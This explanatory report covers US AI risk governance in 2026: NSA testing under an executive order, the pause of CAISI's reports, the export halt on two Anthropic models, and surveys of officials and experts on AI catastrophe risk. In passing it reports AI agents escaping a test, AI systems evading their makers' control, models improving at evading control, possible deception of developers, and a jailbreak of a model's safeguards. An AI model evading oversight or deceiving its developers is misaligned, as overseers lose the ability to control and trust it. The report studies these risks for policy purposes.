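*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.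 An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order does not permit officials to make this arrangement a mandatory licence.

Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order does not mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA in charge of the work and gives NIST's director a consulting role.

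The order was a substantial response to the danger of AI-assisted hacking, but it had some obvious gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer could decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that the order provided no new money. It also describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to security against outside threats. A model that was poor at hacking but likely to deceive its developers would not meet the order's definition.

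Some critics thought the order went too far. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA would label models using a secret test "you can't see or contest". Companies cannot refuse the label, although they can refuse to hand over their models.

By August the NSA was talking to the leading developers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not say whether any company had supplied an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

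The NSA also has its own uses for these models. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to assess how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This work makes the agency's staff unusually well qualified to judge hacking ability, but it also gives the agency a reason to keep the results secret other than sparing anyone embarrassment.

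### Why did CAISI stop publishing?

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyber attacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

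Secrecy could plausibly explain part of this. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could show criminals which model to use and for what. It might also reveal the NSA's classified threshold. CAISI was still expected to test models and work with other agencies, so the findings could reach people inside government who needed them.

But the pause lasted longer than the stated reason would suggest. The order's deadline for the classified tests and the voluntary framework was 1 August. More than three months later, CAISI had not resumed publication, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The work may have run late, though, and Kosiba's remarks in August did not establish that the programme was fully running.

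The pause also seems to have covered reports that were not very sensitive. CAISI had published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025 and May 2026. Anyone could already download DeepSeek's models, so a foreign government could have run similar tests itself, while American companies could use the reports to avoid insecure products.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made this argument in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise and supported the administration's aim of securing important systems. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" alongside the classified work. His proposal would have kept dangerous details secret while still allowing CAISI to publish other findings.

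Rivalry between agencies could explain why the pause was so broad, even if no one objected to a particular finding. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to people who spoke to the Journal. An agency that has just won control of testing may not want another office to publish competing results. The available evidence supports a mixture of secrecy and rivalry better than the suppression of a specific warning, since no one has publicly identified a report that officials blocked because of its conclusions. However, this is only weak evidence against suppression, because a blocked report would be hard for outsiders to discover.

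The lack of published reports also makes it hard to judge the quality of CAISI's work. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI found but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have found many and told the companies in confidence.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

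On 12 June, three days after news of the pause broke, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. This was the administration's strongest action against an AI company's products. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic could not easily separate them from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

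Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, quotes an export control expert who said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Export control experts also pointed out that customers normally use AI models remotely and that the regulations do not cover remote access, which raised questions about the department's legal authority.

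Anthropic disputed the basis of the decision. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had uncovered a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, but more than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

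It is hard to find out what the government's own specialists thought. Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks to test Fable's safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the directive was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were made elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

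Transformer describes a much smaller role for CAISI. CAISI staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their results apparently had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the President, including Bessent, Wiles, business leaders and the former AI adviser David Sacks.

Kessler's testimony does not really contradict this. CAISI could have assessed the models while others decided what to do, and he did not tell the committee that CAISI had recommended the restriction. Without seeing the assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether Lutnick followed his specialists or overruled them. If the tests showed that Fable's safeguards were strong, Lutnick would have been discounting his specialists' reassurance, not a warning.

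The Commerce Department soon eased its restrictions, which had temporarily cut off even parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department allowed a list of approved organisations to use the model again. It later lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks".

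Kessler told the committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve this type of letter, and that no interagency review had taken place. This allowed the government to act within days of Fable's release, but it also meant that nobody outside the Commerce Department was formally required to check the evidence before hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product.

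The episode makes it hard to claim that the administration generally ignored AI risks, since it was willing to interrupt a leading American company's business over a possible threat. Kessler added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order, which suggests that the voluntary system was not entirely voluntary.

### Who runs CAISI?

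CAISI had several changes of leadership in 2026, and accounts of the first one differ. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead it in April, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when he was replaced.

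Other outlets report that Burns was dismissed. Transformer says that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility toward Anthropic. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* also says that he lost the post over his ties to the company. The Associated Press says that the director was hired and fired within days but gives no reason.

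The accounts agree that Burns was out within days, but differ on whether he had properly started, whether the White House or the Commerce Department made the decision, and why. A reasonable objection to his appointment was that he would have been in charge of testing his recent employer's models. In its statement, the Commerce Department praised Fall's "scientific leadership" but did not mention a conflict of interest.

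Fall was director for about three months. Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*, reported his resignation on 21 July. An official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary", although the department had announced Fall in April simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST only at the end of June, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by early November.

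By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes these details to the news site The Information.

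On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

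The official reason for the move has some merit. If Transformer is right about the Anthropic decision, CAISI had the relevant expertise in June and hardly anyone with power used it. Staff who work near the President's advisers might be heard sooner. Supporters also think the move could bring more money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

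Officials could soften or withhold findings that might upset the technology industry, although there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding. Cairncross, one of the two officials due to supervise the centre's leaders, had helped stop its public reports. Anyone checking whether its conclusions changed after the move would therefore have no recent public reports to compare.

These changes did not suppress a particular warning. If the reports about his Anthropic ties are correct, Burns lost his post because of where he had worked, before he could produce any findings. The new reporting lines could give specialists more influence over policy but less freedom to contradict it.

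### The risks that prompted action

The administration acted most firmly when it could imagine a specific adversary. The June order concerns hacking, and the restrictions on Anthropic were meant to keep the company's models away from foreign military intelligence. British ministers had also found it easier to warn specifically about cyber attacks than about AI systems acting on their own.

The government took a softer approach to loss of control. In September, after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. A presidential memorandum of 5 June had already required the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. That requirement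 protects the government as a customer but does not tell developers how to contain a model during testing.

A difference in priorities explains this pattern better than a general effort to silence specialists. Officials who wanted to hide every AI danger would not have expanded testing or publicly called a new model a national security threat. But priorities do not explain why CAISI's less sensitive reports had to stop, because an administration can regard hacking as the more urgent danger and still let its scientists publish what they know about the others.

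## How far apart are officials and outside experts?

None of the main surveys of 2025 and 2026 asked officials and outside experts, as separate groups, how likely the same AI catastrophe was. The closest comparisons suggest that American officials who work on AI are about as worried as outside specialists. Both groups are divided internally, and many people in both think governments are doing too little about risks they have already recognised.

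### A survey of American national security practitioners

The best evidence on what officials think comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers 111 practitioners gave between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked in the US government or still did, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and White House staff. The others were academics, technologists and private-sector specialists who work closely with the security agencies.

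Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Few answers were close to the median. The middle half ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Her own figures do not support this, since at least half of the respondents thought it would probably not happen.

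The respondents may have been picturing different events, because the published question sets no minimum for how long AI must be out of control or how much harm it must do. On a loose reading, the July escape of OpenAI's test agents, which the company disclosed six days after the survey closed, already counts as AI operating outside human control, so the right answer was close to 100%. If "outside human control" means that people can never regain control, 33% is very high.

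Answers to another question suggest that many respondents were thinking of a milder loss of control. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% put the probability at 10% or more. Most gave lower figures, commonly between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. Since respondents as a group expect AI to escape control fairly often but rarely to kill millions, they must think most escapes would be containable.

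The most widely publicised result concerns how much risk is acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what probability of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI, then compared each person's limit with their own estimate of the risk. Of those who gave usable answers to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their limit. But only 56 people did so, which makes the 61% about 34 people, or less than a third of the full sample. The figure also includes both the 45% whose estimate was above their limit and the 16% whose two answers fell in the same range. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), attributes this view to "a majority of national security experts", which the data don't support.

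The way the institute recruited respondents probably made the survey overstate how worried American security officials are in general, as its authors partly acknowledge. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered $150 for a completed survey. More than 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who think AI is overhyped, or who never think about it, had less reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions.

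In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. There is no sign that this influenced anyone's answers, but a sceptical minister would probably raise the connection. The survey is still valuable because it reached people who rarely answer such questions. Bridget Williams, a co-author who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, said her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach.

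### What outside experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts recruited from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, see each other's figures and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

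The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no additional measures. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or copying itself. Misuse of AI for weapons and cyber attacks came next at 21%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%. These figures cannot be added, because one disaster could belong to several categories. The researchers did not ask the panel for the chance that at least one would happen.

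The researchers also defined "catastrophic" broadly. An outcome qualified if it involved more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Fraud on a large enough scale could therefore count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test showed that some existing harms already cost more than that every year.

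The panel's figures are probably somewhat high. They are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, and only participants who claimed expertise in a risk rated it, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. Some participants volunteered rather than being invited. Of the 826 people the researchers invited through channels they could track, one in five completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

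The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) draws on a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyber attack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

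Their figures were far lower for a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progressed slowly, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rose to 1% and 5%. The same expert could therefore tell an official that "the risk from AI" is 62% or 0.08%, depending on the size of the event, the deadline and the assumed pace of progress.

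An Australian exercise most closely followed the way a government assesses risk. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that 64 experts in AI and governance applied the method behind Britain's risk register to five AI threats. They judged it 10–20% likely that an AI company would lose control of a model within five years, causing at least moderate harm. They gave a figure of 40–50% for AI giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as the means to build a biological weapon.

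The harm threshold was low, at more than nine deaths or $20 million in economic costs. On the British scale, ten deaths would score only 2 out of 5. The article nevertheless calls loss of control comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. The Australian experts estimated the severity of harm separately, but a 10–20% chance of crossing that low threshold does not imply the same chance of a disaster on the scale of the register's worst-case pandemic.

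The exercise was also part of a political argument. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) presented the results as new evidence in a dispute within the governing Labor party over AI regulation. Good Ancestors put the results to the government in *Horizon 2*, a submission on cyber security.

### The same risk over ten, five and two years

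The practitioners estimated risk over ten years, but Britain's register covers the next five years, or two for malicious acts. Comparing their estimates with the register's scores requires converting to the same time period first.

The simplest conversion assumes that the danger is the same every year. If the chance of an event over ten years is *p*, then the chance over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/10). For example, a 33% risk over ten years means a 67% chance of getting through them safely. The chance of getting through five years is the square root of 0.67, or about 82%, so the five-year risk is about 18%. Halving 33% gives 16.5%, which is slightly too low because the event can first happen in the second five years only if it didn't happen in the first five.

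The table applies this to a 10% and a 33% risk, and adds a version of each in which the danger doubles every two years. The number in brackets is the likelihood score each figure would get under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, where 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4 and anything higher scores 5.

| Risk over ten years | Ten years | Five years | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, constant danger | 10% (4) | 5.1% (4) | 2.1% (3) |
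| 10%, danger doubling every two years | 10% (4) | 1.6% (3) | 0.3% (2) |
| 33%, constant danger | 33% (5) | 18% (4) | 7.7% (4) |
| 33%, danger doubling every two years | 33% (5) | 5.8% (4) | 1.3% (3) |

The practitioners' 33% would get the top score if an assessor put it straight into the register, but it scores 4 once converted to either of the register's own periods. The 10% risk scores 4 over five years but 3 over two, so its score could depend on whether officials class an AI system's escape from control as an accident or a malicious act. An estimate of 9% instead of 10% would score 3 even over five years.

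Something similar has happened to ordinary risks. The trade magazine Professional Security notes that the register used to assess all risks over two years and now assesses those without malicious intent over five. For an accident with a constant 0.4% chance each year, that change alone would raise the assessed likelihood from about 0.8% to 2%, and the score from 2 to 3 under the current bands.

Assuming that the danger stays constant is reasonable for some natural hazards, but probably not for AI. The practitioners' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032. A five-year assessment that began in 2026 would end before then and miss much of what worries them. If the danger doubles every two years, the 33% risk comes to only 5.8% in the first five years. If those years pass safely, the chance over the next five would be about 29%, enough for the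 top score. A government that relied on the score would therefore see it rise only as the most dangerous years began.

Assuming a constant level of risk could instead understate the near-term risk, because the danger might peak early and then fall if developers learn to control their systems better.

Rankings also depend on the time horizon. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, leaders and experts ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th of 33 risks over two years but 5th over ten. According to the Forum, no risk rose further between the two rankings. A minister shown only the two-year ranking could reasonably conclude that AI was one of the least urgent problems.

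### Which answers can be compared?

The main estimates differ in at least one important way: the event they describe, the period they cover or how the group's answers were summarised.

| Source | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operates outside human control | ten years | median 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI-caused catastrophe kills over 10 million | to 2050 | 26% of respondents say 10% or more |
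| Saeri and colleagues | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or similar harm | five years | mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | to 2050 | median 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | to 2050 | median 1–5%, depending on AI progress |
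| The Strategist | AI company loses control, causing over nine deaths or $20 million in costs | five years | 10–20% |

The American practitioners and the Australian experts gave similar estimates for loss of control, but the match could easily be a coincidence because they were asked different questions. The Americans' 33% over ten years converts to 18% over five, which is inside the Australian range of 10–20%. However, the Australians were estimating the chance of an escape that also did a certain amount of harm, while the Americans were asked only whether AI would be out of control. The Americans' figure would presumably have been lower if they had considered only harmful cases.

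Estimates of mass deaths by 2050 provide a better comparison. Practitioners typically put the chance of more than 10 million deaths at 1–5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave the same range for the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Their estimate for more than 10 million deaths would have to be at least as high, since it would include any disaster of that size. Outside experts therefore look at least as worried as practitioners. However, the practitioners answered in broad ranges, which could hide a modest difference in either direction.

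The two expert panels seem further apart from each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that if its smaller event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. If the chance of that event by 2050 is 62%, the chance by 2031 is roughly 16%. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to a single category of risk over a slightly shorter period, although its threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, not 50. The two panels used the same financial threshold, so the different death thresholds may not explain much of the gap. But the Delphi panel also counted intangible harms, reported a mean instead of a median and consisted of specialists rating their own subjects, any of which could account for the gap.

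Saeri and colleagues discuss a much bigger difference between their panel's estimates and those of earlier forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%. One of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so most of the apparent disagreement may come from the definition.

The surveys are also less independent than they look. Two of the practitioner survey's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped develop its questions. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors and Tkeshelashvili are among the Delphi study's many co-authors, many of whom also sat on its panel. People in such a small community may share assumptions as well as good information, so three similar results should not count as three separate confirmations.

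### Do officials and experts disagree?

The practitioner survey covers officials who have thought about AI, and their views appear much like those of outside experts. Far less is known about the views of other officials, who are the majority in any government and include many of the people who set budgets and draft laws.

Two older surveys give some idea of what officials might think. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, town and city officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43% to 68%.

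Yet 52% of the officials felt they did not know enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any in the next few years. An official in that position may have no estimate of catastrophic risk to compare with an expert's. The results are too old to describe opinion in late 2026, but they show that officials' views can change a lot in a year.

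The World Economic Forum asked the same questions of more than 1,300 people, including some in government, academia and business. These groups broadly agreed on the most severe risks over two years. That is some evidence against a general divide between officials and experts, but it concerns rankings of global risks, and groups that agree about trade conflict or disinformation may still disagree about AI systems escaping control.

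None of this measures the gap between experts and a government's own assessment, because the practitioners answered as individuals and in confidence. The British government has not published the scores for its own loss-of-control scenarios. If it did, an analyst could convert the survey results to the same period and compare them with the scores, provided the scenarios were similar enough.

Divisions within each group are easier to see. The practitioners clustered at opposite ends of the scale on loss of control. They also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI with human-level abilities, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. The experts on the Delphi panel disagreed most sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

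Professional background may also matter. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that the security practitioners agreed more about AI and biological weapons than do the people she speaks to who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. About a third of the practitioners thought AI was already making such weapons meaningfully easier to develop, and slightly more expected it to do so within two or three years. But only 25 people answered that part of the survey, and Hopkins was comparing their answers with what she had heard in her own conversations. She also quoted the combined figure of 70% as if all of those respondents thought AI was already having this effect.

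### Judgement and action

In their foreword to the practitioner survey, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, argue that the national security community has largely judged AI correctly, and that the important gap is between this judgement and what its institutions do.

The answers give some support for this. When asked about the biggest weaknesses in defending against AI threats, 59% of practitioners chose the speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Many wrote that the government had no process for deciding how to respond to warning signs. On cyber security, none were highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope, and only 28% were somewhat confident. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted another complaint, that the government cannot check AI companies' claims about their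 own products.

On average, these practitioners leaned slightly towards caution over speed in AI development, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Nearly half of the respondents with government experience had worked at the Defense Department, so the strategy and the survey may reflect different views within one institution.

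Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about institutions too. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, and of its international network between April and June 2026. They received 362 responses, 237 of them complete. Only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI, and more than 80% expected international rules to be more fragmented than coherent by 2035. Of those who gave their sector, 12% worked for a national government, and 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or over.

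These results cannot show whether foreign policy experts fear a catastrophe more or less than the other groups do, because the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, covers who will control advanced AI and how countries will govern it, but not the probability of a disaster. Respondents rated what effect a serious accident would have if it happened, and more than 70% thought it would make governance more coherent. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report this as more than 70% calling a serious accident the most likely trigger for change, but respondents did not say that an accident was more likely than a treaty to bring about change.

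In Australia, between 78% and 93% of the experts called government measures inadequate, depending on the threat. However, people who specialise in a risk tend to think it deserves more attention, and the panel did not have to weigh AI against hospitals or defence. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters were less pessimistic about government action. Their median estimate was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US government's June order against two Anthropic models, issued two days after the survey closed, did not count because both had already been released.

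The practitioners' complaints are better evidence of a gap between judgement and action, because they know their institutions from the inside. But they do not all want the same action. One wrote that leadership "has focused too much on the risk", to the detriment of innovation. When asked how much risk is acceptable, 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. Two officials could therefore agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

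## Why do warnings weaken on the way to decision-makers?

Officials who take AI risks seriously still have to get their warnings to people with the authority to act. A warning can lose force on the way without anyone meaning to suppress it. Analysts may miss it among other reports, it may fall outside every office's responsibilities, or a group may weaken it to reach agreement.

Much of the evidence comes from inquiries into disasters, especially the Covid-19 pandemic and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Investigators examined these cases because they ended badly, so the evidence shows how warnings fail but not how often.

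### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the US government when it was already reading Japan's coded diplomatic messages. She concluded that American officials had plenty of relevant information, but far more that was irrelevant. She called clues that point to a particular danger *signals*, and competing clues that point elsewhere or nowhere *noise*.

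In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. After the attack, this looked like preparation for a bombing raid. But Japan had been asking about ships in other ports too, and officers in Washington mostly took the message as a sign of thorough spying. Nobody sent it to the commanders in Hawaii. The navy did send them a "war warning" on 27 November, but it named possible targets in Southeast Asia, and the army commander in Hawaii guarded against sabotage instead of an air raid.

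To show that officials missed a signal about AI, a historian would need everything they were reading at the time. A minister who read AISI's December 2025 report that winter could not have known which of its findings would soon seem prophetic. Its finding that models were getting better at evading control looks like a missed signal now that AI agents have escaped a test, but the report also tracked hacking and other abilities.

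Collecting more information does not necessarily help. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) notes that closer surveillance for new diseases also produces more false alarms, which can make people cynical about the next warning.

### Risks that nobody owns

Governments divide their work by subject, so a risk that spans several may be nobody's main concern. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people involved in AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. They concluded that catastrophic risk often "falls between the cracks" and loses priority almost by accident, because politicians and officials are short of time. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Another, who had written AI policy,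 did not know what the response would be if AI caused an international crisis.

The sample was small, the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts, and the interviews took place in 2019 and 2020, before most governments paid much attention to advanced AI. Still, the explanation is plausible. Even a warning that no official rejects can lead to no action if dealing with it is not part of anyone's job.

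In September 2025, The Strategist wrote that nobody in Australia was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI, although the medicines regulator was well placed to deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aviation. The article argued for new laws and a new institute, so its writers had a reason to stress this gap. Britain left a similar gap by regulating AI where it is used and listing it as a chronic risk, which needs no emergency scenario. A risk can also lose the department responsible for it, as may have happened to Britain's loss-of-control scenarios when the government abolished its technology department.

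### Drafting by consensus

Official assessments often give the view of a group whose members have to agree on the text. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. All five might sign a statement that it is "possible but unlikely", which would hide both the 1% and the 40% estimates. The need to agree makes a text too reassuring when the group is also more afraid of exaggerating a danger than of understating it.

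Keynyn Brysse and colleagues found such a fear among climate scientists. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), they compared earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists had tended to underestimate several important effects of warming. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. In 2007, for instance, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 cm by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because scientists did not understand it well enough to give a figure. The panel disclosed the omission, but anyone who read only the range would have missed it.

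These norms may be weaker in AI, where some researchers at leading companies have made very alarming estimates in public. But advisers do soften their language for officials. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees, who had tried to alert decision-makers to the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), said that talk of "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders. The interviewee thought "tail end risk mitigation" might fit their existing ideas better. The milder phrase might secure a meeting, but the reader learns much less from it. Outsiders usually see only the final text of a government's AI assessment, so it is hard for them to know how much it has been softened.

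Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, defended giving ministers a consensus view. He told the Covid-19 Inquiry that making them choose between competing scientific views "in the heat of an emergency" would be unhelpful. Hallett accepted that this might be true during a crisis, but thought ministers should hear about disagreements beforehand, when they have time to question them.

### Summaries that lose the worst case

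The worst outcome is usually the least certain part of an assessment, which makes it easy to cut. In February 2013, a British expert committee on dangerous pathogens advised the health department about new infectious diseases. It thought there would likely be another outbreak like SARS, a coronavirus that had killed 774 people worldwide in 2002–03, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that.

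According to Hallett, the department then based its scenario on SARS alone. The national risk assessments of 2014 and 2019 put deaths from a new disease other than flu at 200. The experts had said they could not judge a worse scenario, but the planners ended up assuming that none would occur. By June 2023, official figures linked more than 225,000 British deaths to Covid-19.

The 2014 and 2016 assessments also excluded any event with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. A coronavirus pandemic was far more likely than that, so this rule doesn't explain why they omitted it. But a rule like this excludes any AI disaster that falls below the threshold, however many people it might kill.

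AI companies face a similar problem when they write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that the main claim is often a simple yes or no, such as that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". An executive who reads only that claim won't learn what doubts remain.

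Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of one safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every part, since 0.993 to the power of seven is about 0.95. If the developer were only 95% sure of each part, confidence in the conclusion would drop to about 70%. This calculation assumes the parts are independent, and confidence would fall less in an argument with several separate lines of support. But the main claim would be worded the same at 70% as at 95%, so a government that relied on it would be no better informed than the executive.

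### Too few people who understand the warning

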